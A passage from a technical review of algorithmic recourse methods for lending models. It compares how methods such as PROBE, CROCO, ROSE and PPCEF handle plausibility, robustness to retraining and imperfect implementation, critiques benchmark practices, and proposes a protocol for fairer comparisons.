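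PROPLACE always finds a solution if at least one training case remains valid under every permitted change to the model. In the experiments, all of its recommendations remained valid after retraining, with an average Local Outlier Factor between 1.04 and 1.24. However, the region it searches has no density threshold, and a weighted average of real people can fall in a gap between them.

PROPLACE also looks for the nearest qualifying profile, so its recommendation usually leaves no margin under the least favourable permitted model. If the bank adopts that model, a tiny shortfall can lead to refusal. "Robust" in the paper's title refers only to changes in the model, and Jiang and colleagues list noise in carrying out a recommendation as a separate topic.

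### Whether density protects against retraining

An earlier paper by Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) deals with counterfactuals when several models fit the data about equally well. A dense profile might seem safe in that case, because models trained on similar data should agree where data are plentiful. In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) counted how many of 30 retrained models approved each recommendation. They included PPCEF, a method that requires median density but has no protection against model changes. They retrained the models either on the original data plus a sample of new data or, as a harder test, on new data alone.

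| Data and model | Accuracy of the model | Approval after adding data | Approval with new data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons, neural network | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Moons, logistic regression | 85.3% | 73% | 67% |
| Diabetes, neural network | 77.9% | 87% | 74% |
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 75.2% | 37% | 39% |
| Heloc, neural network | 71.1% | 80% | 65% |
| Heloc, logistic regression | 68.1% | 42% | 42% |

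Moons is an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, which a neural network can separate almost perfectly. High density made PPCEF's recommendations fully robust to retraining there, as it does in the income example when a gap separates the groups. On Diabetes and Heloc, where the groups overlap, it made them only partly robust. With logistic regression, most retrained models rejected the recommended profiles, although these were closer to real cases than those of any other method in the comparison. Approval rates below 50 per cent may mean that the search tends to find profiles that the original model is unusually likely to approve.

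Kostrzewa and colleagues propose CROCE (Consensus-Robust Counterfactual Explanations), which trains 40 models on random resamples of the data and records their average approval probability, or consensus, for each training case. A normalizing flow then learns the density of profiles at each level of consensus. To make a recommendation, CROCE looks for a nearby profile that reaches the median log-density at a consensus of at least γ, which the user chooses. It has no separate term for approval by the current model, but that model approved almost all of the recommendations in nearly every setting.

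The drawbacks of this protection depend on the model. With logistic regression on Diabetes and γ = 0.7, approval after adding data rose from 37 per cent with PPCEF to 100 per cent. However, the sum of changes rose from 0.75 to 1.90, and the profiles became less realistic, as their average distance to the ten nearest real cases in the target class rose from 0.28 to 0.47. With a neural network on the same data, approval rose from 87 to 98 per cent, the changes were slightly smaller, and the distance to real cases was almost the same.

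None of these tests perturbed the recommended profile x'. Kostrzewa and colleagues state that they address only model change, which they distinguish from imperfect execution. High consensus at x' may well come with some margin around it, but they did not measure how often the models would approve x' + ε.

### When one margin covers several changes

A margin protects against several changes at once if each shifts the applicant or the approval line by only a limited amount. Suppose the applicant deviates with a standard deviation of 0.3 and, independently, retraining shifts the approval line with a standard deviation of 0.2. The gap between them then has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36. Limiting the chance of refusal to 5 per cent requires a margin of 0.59. This is much less than 0.82, the sum of the margins that each change would require separately, because large unfavourable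 shifts in both rarely happen together. If a bank allowed only for the applicant's deviations, it would use a margin of 0.49, and the chance of refusal would be 8.6 per cent.

The same margin may not be enough if retraining tilts the line. Suppose the new model gives savings a weight of 0.91 and income a weight of 0.42, instead of 0.71 each, and keeps the same threshold. The score at (1.5, 0) falls from 0.50 to 0.41, so the applicant is still comfortably approved. At (1.5, 1.5), where income is far above average and savings are not, the score falls to −0.10 and the model refuses. Both profiles had the same margin and the same chance of refusal under the old model. Plausibility helps here because a tilt has less effect on people whose income and savings are in balance. A margin is still needed, though, since the tilted model also refuses the plausible profile (1.01, 0).

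Neither a margin nor density helps when recourse itself causes the model to change. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) describes an insurer that predicts a car's risk partly from whether it is a minivan. Careful drivers tend to buy minivans, but buying one does not make a driver careful. If the insurer recommends minivans, careless drivers buy them too, and the type of car becomes a weaker predictor of risk. A model retrained on these drivers will rely less on the type of car and may no longer rate drivers who followed the recommendation as low-risk.

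The bank in the income example could face the same problem if savings predict repayment only because high earners save more. An applicant might raise savings alone by 2.12 and reach u = 1.5, well past the line. If enough applicants did this, a retrained model would learn to ignore savings. Neither raising savings further nor choosing a combination that many real borrowers share would help.

König and colleagues propose recommending only actions that improve the outcome itself as well as the prediction. This requires knowing what causes the outcome, and their strict version assumes a complete causal model. They also note that if many applicants improve and the bank can make only a limited number of loans, the approval threshold may rise. An applicant who has really improved may then still be rejected, unless their margin over the original threshold is larger than the rise.

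### Training the model for both

All of these methods take the bank's model as given. *Counterfactual Training* instead changes how the model learns, and finds that plausibility and one kind of robustness can improve together. The procedure uses the counterfactuals it generates during training in two ways:

- It compares finished counterfactuals with real members of the target class, and penalises the model for treating the counterfactuals as more typical of that class than the real cases.
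- It takes unfinished counterfactuals that are still close to the original case and trains the model to keep giving them the original label.

The researchers compared this with ordinary training for the same neural network on nine datasets. On three of the four real tabular datasets, counterfactuals were about 10 per cent closer to real cases on average, and on the fourth, Adult, they did not change significantly. A second measure, which compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole target class, improved by 25 to 63 per cent on all four. The new models were also much better at classifying test cases that an attacker had altered slightly to cause mistakes. When the alterations were large enough, the accuracy of some ordinary models fell almost to zero. Each of the two components alone improved plausibility and resistance to attack, but using them together gave the most consistent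 results.

However, the share of searches that ended in an approved profile fell from 99 to 68 per cent on Adult and from 100 to 72 per cent on credit default data. The researchers do not consider this a flaw, because longer searches can find more approved profiles and an approved profile may still require too much change to be useful. But an applicant receives no recommendation when the search fails.

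Resistance to attack here means that the model keeps its decision about a real test case when that person's features change slightly. If an applicant's recommended profile is that of a real approved person, and no change within the tested size would flip the model's decision about that person, the applicant could miss the target by that much and still be approved. A search that stops at the decision boundary gives no such protection, because even the most resistant model has a boundary, and a small miss there can leave the applicant on the side it refuses.

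## What each method guarantees and how to compare results

A bank choosing among these methods needs to know what each one guarantees. The terms "plausible" and "robust" are too vague for that, so the table gives the four problem definitions.

| Requirement | Assumption about how people carry out the recommendation | Promise | What someone has to choose | What the promise leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
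| Density constraint on x' | They reach x' exactly | The model approves x', and the estimated density at that single point is at least δ | A density model, the group it describes, and δ | Every other profile, however close to x' |
| Worst-case set | They end up somewhere in a set around x' | The model approves every point in the set | The shape of the set and its radius ρ | Deviations outside the set, and how likely any deviation is |
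| Limit on the chance of failure | Their deviations follow a known distribution, usually Gaussian with standard deviation σ | The model refuses at most a share r of the implemented profiles | The distribution, σ and r | How far short a refused person fell, and errors in the distribution |
| Density-weighted accumulated noise | Every step adds a deviation that grows with the step and leans towards common profiles | The model refuses at most a chosen share of the end points of simulated routes | A density model, σ, the size η of a standard action, and the share | Corrections that people make on the way |

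The density constraint is the only one that limits how unusual x' can be.

Methods differ in how strictly they enforce these requirements. The exact search of Maragno and colleagues enforces its requirement up to a numerical tolerance. PPCEF and PROBE only penalise violations, and ROSE only rewards a learned policy for staying under the limit, so their final profiles need checking.

For the average applicant in the income example, the four definitions give four different recommendations. The next table uses a median density threshold, a radius of 0.3, and a 5 per cent limit on refusals. For the fourth definition, it uses a single density-weighted deviation instead of several steps.

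| Requirement | Recommended u | Refusals, Gaussian noise | Refusals, density-weighted noise | Refusals, causal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median density | 1.00 | 50% | 56% | 50% |
| Worst case, radius 0.3 | 1.30 | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| At most 5% under Gaussian noise | 1.49 | 5% | 7% | 13% |
| At most 5% under density-weighted noise | 1.56 | 3% | 5% | 10% |

The last method has the lowest refusal rate in every column because it recommends the largest change for the applicant, so refusal rates alone don't show which method is best. The Gaussian method with r set to about 3 per cent gives the same recommendation.

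### Settings that look like differences between methods

With a linear model, choosing a radius also amounts to choosing a chance of refusal. A worst-case method with radius ρ and a probabilistic method with limit r recommend the same profile when

ρ = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − r).

With σ = 0.3, a radius of 0.3 corresponds to r = 16 per cent. Suppose one researcher runs the worst-case method at that radius and another runs the probabilistic method at r = 35 per cent. The second method appears to require a 14 per cent smaller change (1.12 against 1.30) and to fail more than twice as often, but the whole difference comes from the settings.

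In one published comparison, Xuan and colleagues ran PROBE with a target invalidation rate of r = 35 per cent but set the limit for ROSE at 25 per cent. PROBE met its target under Gaussian noise on all three datasets, but it does poorly when methods are ranked by lowest invalidation rate. Xuan and colleagues tuned the baselines to reduce the invalidation rate under Gaussian noise, and a lower r would normally have reduced it, so they probably did not vary r.

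Giving two methods the same target does not make them comparable. Guyomard and colleagues ran CROCO and PROBE at the same seven targets, but PROBE applies the target to an estimate of the invalidation rate, while CROCO applies it to an upper bound. At their settings, a target of 35 per cent requires CROCO to reach a soft rate of at most 7.5 per cent, which is much stricter than PROBE's requirement. Their main comparison avoids this problem by plotting a curve for each method, showing the invalidation rate it achieved against the distance it required.

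The paper on PROBE shows what can go wrong without such curves. In the introduction, Pawelczyk and colleagues write that PROBE's recommendations cost a third as much as those of two worst-case baselines, ARAR and ROAR, and are also more robust. With logistic regression, ARAR's results contradict the claim about robustness on two of the three datasets, and ROAR's do so on all three:

| Data | PROBE: refusals, cost | ARAR: refusals, cost | ROAR: refusals, cost |
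|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 34%, 1.56 | 2%, 2.68 | 0%, 3.56 |
| COMPAS | 28%, 0.63 | 0%, 1.74 | 0%, 2.99 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 24%, 0.60 | 35%, 1.27 | 0%, 1.74 |

The baselines cost between 1.7 and 4.7 times as much as PROBE, which supports the claim about cost. When a baseline is safer but has a higher cost, the better method depends on how much a refusal would harm the applicant.

For the neural networks, ROAR's recommendations still failed at most 1 per cent of the time on Adult and COMPAS, but they had 14 and 8 times the cost of PROBE's, respectively. On Give Me Some Credit, ROAR found recourse for only 6 per cent of people. ARAR rarely found any. PROBE's advantage there is that it does find recommendations.

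ROAR also shows why a low invalidation rate means little unless the distance to the recommendation is reported with it. Xuan and colleagues found that, with a neural network, ROAR's recommendations can be further on average from the people who receive them than the two most distant people in the dataset are from each other. A method can make almost any deviation harmless by recommending a large enough change, if the model still approves profiles that far away.

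### Whom the averages cover

Most papers average the invalidation rate and the cost over only the people for whom a method found a recommendation, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say explicitly that they do this. Such averages can make a method look good because it finds no recommendation for the hard cases. On Adult with a neural network, ARAR's average cost was 0.04, far below any other method's, but it found recommendations for only 3 per cent of people. Pawelczyk and colleagues mark that figure and leave it out of the comparison, as they do whenever a method finds recommendations for fewer than a tenth of people.

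A less extreme case can go unnoticed. In the experiments by Xuan and colleagues on German Credit, CROCO ties for the lowest invalidation rate under Gaussian noise, at 6 per cent, but that rate covers only the 49 per cent of refused applicants who received a recommendation. (On the three datasets that Guyomard and colleagues chose, CROCO found a recommendation for everyone.) The next table multiplies the two shares, as the earlier comparison did for density-weighted noise.

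| Method | Received a recommendation | Refused after following it | Approved, out of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 100% | 23% | 77% |
| PROBE | 100% | 24% | 76% |
| ROSE-one | 82% | 14% | 71% |
| ROSE-mul | 71% | 6% | 67% |
| CoGS | 100% | 39% | 61% |
| Wachter and colleagues | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| CROCO | 49% | 6% | 46% |

In the last column, CROCO falls from joint first to the bottom, behind a method that isn't designed to be robust. A bank deciding between methods needs both columns, because it could reasonably prefer CROCO if it cares mainly about keeping its promises. An applicant who follows bad advice may lose a year, while one who gets no advice loses nothing.

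The same selection distorts average costs. Suppose half of the refused applicants are 0.5 from the approval line and half are 2 from it. One method gives everyone a margin of 0.49, so its recommendations cost 0.99 and 2.49, or 1.74 on average. Another method serves only the nearer half, at a cost of 1.40. Its average cost is 20 per cent lower, but each person it serves gets a recommendation that costs 41 per cent more than the first method's. Comparing costs only on the people whom both methods serve avoids this problem and would also allow a paired test. Xuan and colleagues compared ROSE with CROCO using t-tests for independent samples, although both methods were applied to the same applicants.

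An average failure rate can also hide how risk varies across applicants. On Adult, PROBE's recommendations failed 35 per cent of the time under Gaussian noise and 37 per cent under density-weighted noise, which Xuan and colleagues describe as comparable. But the standard deviation across applicants was 0.02 under Gaussian noise and 0.40 under density-weighted noise. It would be 0.48 if every applicant either always succeeded or always failed. So under Gaussian noise everyone faces a risk of about one in three, while under density-weighted noise most people are either nearly safe or nearly certain to be refused. Since PROBE's guarantee limits each applicant's risk to at most r, the share of applicants whose own failure rate is within that limit would be a better test than the mean.

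### One method, two results

PROBE's average cost on Adult with a neural network is 1.43 in its own paper and 12.24 in the paper on ROSE. The invalidation rate is 35 per cent in both. Both teams used the same scaling, target, noise level and network size.

The method of Wachter and colleagues gave a distance of 0.30 in one paper and 0.29 in the other, so a different unit of distance is unlikely to explain the gap. Something went wrong with PROBE's search in the later experiment. PROBE changed 13 features per person there, so a recommendation within the range of the data can be at most 13 away. If all distances were between 0 and 13 and averaged 12.24, their standard deviation could be at most 3.1, but the reported value is 6.64. So some recommendations must lie outside the range of the data, such as a working week longer than anyone's in the census.

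One team trained its networks for 50 passes through the data and the other for 100, and Xuan and colleagues stopped PROBE after 30 seconds per person. Either difference might have affected the results. PROBE also changed all 13 features, while CROCO and the method of Wachter and colleagues changed exactly 6, so the methods may not have been allowed to change the same features.

The reported costs of the other baselines also differ between the two papers. On Adult, the PROBE paper reports a recourse cost of 2.99 for Growing Spheres, the random search baseline, which is twice the cost of PROBE. The ROSE paper reports 0.70 for Growing Spheres, which is one-seventeenth of PROBE's cost in that paper.

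Even the share of people for whom a method finds recourse can differ between papers. *CARLA*, a 2021 comparison of 11 recourse methods by Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, reports that the method of Wachter and colleagues succeeded for 50 per cent of people on Adult with a neural network. The papers on PROBE and ROSE both report 100 per cent, although they took their baselines from the CARLA library, and Ahmed and colleagues report 44 per cent. A recourse method's results depend on the network it explains and on how long the search may run. If researchers have not checked a baseline against its original paper, beating it is weak evidence that a new method is better.

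### Scores that favour one method

Wielopolski and colleagues describe using a single normalizing flow both to guide PPCEF's search and to compute the density scores, so PPCEF is the only method in their comparison that optimised the quantity being scored. This search also favours points where the flow overestimates the density, and scoring with the same flow cannot reveal those errors.

The two outlier scores, Local Outlier Factor (LOF) and Isolation Forest, do not depend on the flow, and they show smaller differences between the methods. On the Law dataset with logistic regression, 100 per cent of PPCEF's recommendations met the density threshold, against 49 per cent for the prototype method CEGP, but their average LOFs were close, at 1.03 and 1.07. On the handwritten digits, 100 per cent of PPCEF's profiles met the threshold, against 18 per cent for CBCE, which recombines real cases. But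 CBCE had the better LOF, 1.02 against 1.12, and was slightly ahead on Isolation Forest. On the Wine data both outlier scores favour PPCEF. PPCEF probably does produce realistic profiles, but its lead over the alternatives is smaller and less consistent than the density figures suggest.

*CEL* compares 14 methods, including PPCEF, and measures plausibility with the same type of flow that PPCEF uses. It justifies this choice by citing the results of Wielopolski and colleagues, and it shares two authors with the PPCEF paper. Although *CEL* and PPCEF fit their flows to different labels, a method built to maximise density under one kind of model still has an advantage when the same kind of model scores the results.

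The choice of noise can favour a method in the same way. Xuan and colleagues, for example, tuned ROSE on kinds of noise that they also used to test it. They do report how the results change with the test noise, and some rankings depend on it. The next table shows failure rates on German Credit under accumulated noise for three sizes of the standard action η. A larger η means less noise for the same recommendation.

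| Method | η = 0.025 | η = 0.05 | η = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE | 70% | 40% | 26% |
| FASTAR | 51% | 49% | 45% |
| CoGS | 41% | 34% | 26% |
| CROCO | 25% | 23% | 19% |
| ROSE-mul | 23% | 19% | 10% |

PROBE is far worse than FASTAR in the first column and far better in the last, although neither method's recommendations changed. No data on applicants favour one value of η over another. ROSE-mul leads in every column, which is better evidence for it than the main results, which use a single setting. Its lead is less secure under one-off density-weighted noise, where it failed 10 per cent of the time against CROCO's 16 per cent at σ² = 0.01, and 23 per cent against 25 per cent at σ² = 0.015.

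A score can also stop measuring anything useful. On Heloc, PPCEF's average LOF was about 65 million with logistic regression, 142 million with a three-layer network and 1.08 with NODE. The log-density ranged only from 31.9 to 32.4 across the three models, so the profiles did not differ in normality nearly as much as their LOF scores did.

Repeated records probably explain the size of these figures. The distance between identical neighbours is zero, and the software library scikit-learn adds 10⁻¹⁰ to avoid dividing by zero, so the neighbours get a density of 10¹⁰. A profile 0.1 away from them then scores about 10⁹, and one such profile in every 15 is enough to produce an average of 65 million. These cases would have little effect on the median, and removing duplicate records first would prevent them.

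### What the benchmark libraries measure

CARLA supplies shared code, data and measures, and the papers on PROBE, CROCO and ROSE built on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues report the number of features changed, the total change, the success rate and the time taken. They also count unnecessary changes (redundancy) and changes to features a person cannot change (violations). None of these measures tests whether approval survives changes to the recommended profile, so each of the three later papers had to add its own noise test.

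The CARLA measure yNN gives the share of the real cases nearest to x' that also receive the favourable decision. It resembles a test with density-weighted deviations because it is based on real profiles near x'. However, the nearest cases can be very close to x' where data are plentiful and far from it where data are sparse. On Adult with a neural network, yNN was 0.23 for the method of Wachter and colleagues and 0.71 for DiCE. The model therefore refused more than three-quarters of the real people closest to the Wachter method's recommendations.

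*RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library specifically for robustness, with nine robust methods and four ordinary ones. Besides validity and distance, it offers five robustness tests. Three concern changes to the model. The first checks whether a recommendation stays valid after retraining, the second checks whether it stays valid under every small change to the parameters, and the third estimates the probability that it stays valid under such changes. The fourth test covers several models trained for the same task. The fifth measures how much the recommendation changes when the applicant's present profile changes slightly, which is the stability that Artelt and colleagues studied.

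The library's demonstration uses 102 cases from the ionosphere radar data. The closest counterfactuals were 2.95 away on average, and none stayed valid after small changes to the model's parameters. The nearest real cases were 5.76 away, and 52 per cent stayed valid. PROPLACE's recommendations were 6.02 away, and all stayed valid. These percentages measure robustness to model changes only. No test in the library moves x', so the results don't show whether a recommendation would still work for an applicant who falls slightly short of it. The library also does not include PROBE or CROCO. Users can add their own tests, and one that adds noise to x' would take only a few lines of code.

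*CEL* is the newest of these libraries, with 18 datasets. It criticises CARLA for leaving each user to choose the model and prepare the data, which is consistent with the disagreements over PROBE and Growing Spheres. *CEL* fixes the models, data splits and preparation, so its comparisons should be easier to repeat. It measures validity, distance, sparsity and plausibility, but has no measure for imperfect implementation. Its main results also average logistic regression with a neural network, which can hide a method's failure on one of them. In Wielopolski and colleagues' experiments on Heloc, CEGP's validity was 100 per cent with logistic regression and 63 per cent with the neural network.

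### A protocol for comparing methods

The following steps would have prevented most of these problems. Each uses tools that at least one of the teams already has.

1. **State the problem definition.** Say whether the deviation affects the starting point, the recommended profile or the model, and give the set or the distribution with its size in ordinary units. A σ² of 0.01 on features scaled from 0 to 1 means little to a loan officer, and ten working hours a week means a lot.

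2. **Reproduce each baseline first.** Run it on a dataset from its own paper and compare the cost, the validity and the invalidation rate. Check that the recommended profiles stay inside the range of the data. This would have caught PROBE's distance of 12.24.

3. **Match the rates that methods achieve, not the targets they receive.** Adjust every method on one group of applicants until its measured invalidation rate is, for example, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. Then compare costs on a second group, since settings tuned on one group will look slightly too good on it.

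4. **Plot cost against invalidation.** Draw a curve for each method and include the method of Wachter and colleagues with a rising target score. It usually appears as a single point on the decision boundary, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. With a linear model, Gaussian noise and straight-line distance, its curve is the best that any method can achieve if people can change every feature, because the chance of refusal depends only on the score and this method takes the shortest route to a given score. A new method can show an advantage only with other models, costs or kinds of noise.

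5. **Report validity beside every average.** Give the share of people who received a recommendation and the share of all applicants who would end up approved. Compare costs on the people whom every method served. Add the share of people whose own invalidation rate meets the target.

6. **Test under several kinds of noise.** Use Gaussian and density-weighted noise, and hand-set ranges or a causal model where someone can supply them, each at two or more sizes. Include at least one kind that no method in the comparison was tuned for. If the order of the methods changes from one to another, the honest result is that the ranking depends on how people deviate, which nobody has measured.

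7. **Score density with an independent model.** Fit it to people whom the methods did not use, and choose a different type from the one any contestant optimises, such as kernel density estimation where a contestant uses a flow. Remove duplicate records and report medians. Score some real, held-out members of the target class in the same way. About half of them should pass a median threshold, and if far fewer do, the density model is at fault.

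8. **Publish the recommended profiles.** A file with each person's x, x' and the fitted model would let anyone apply a new noise distribution later without rerunning the search. If a lender ever records how far its applicants end up from their targets, researchers could then score the old recommendations against the real deviations.
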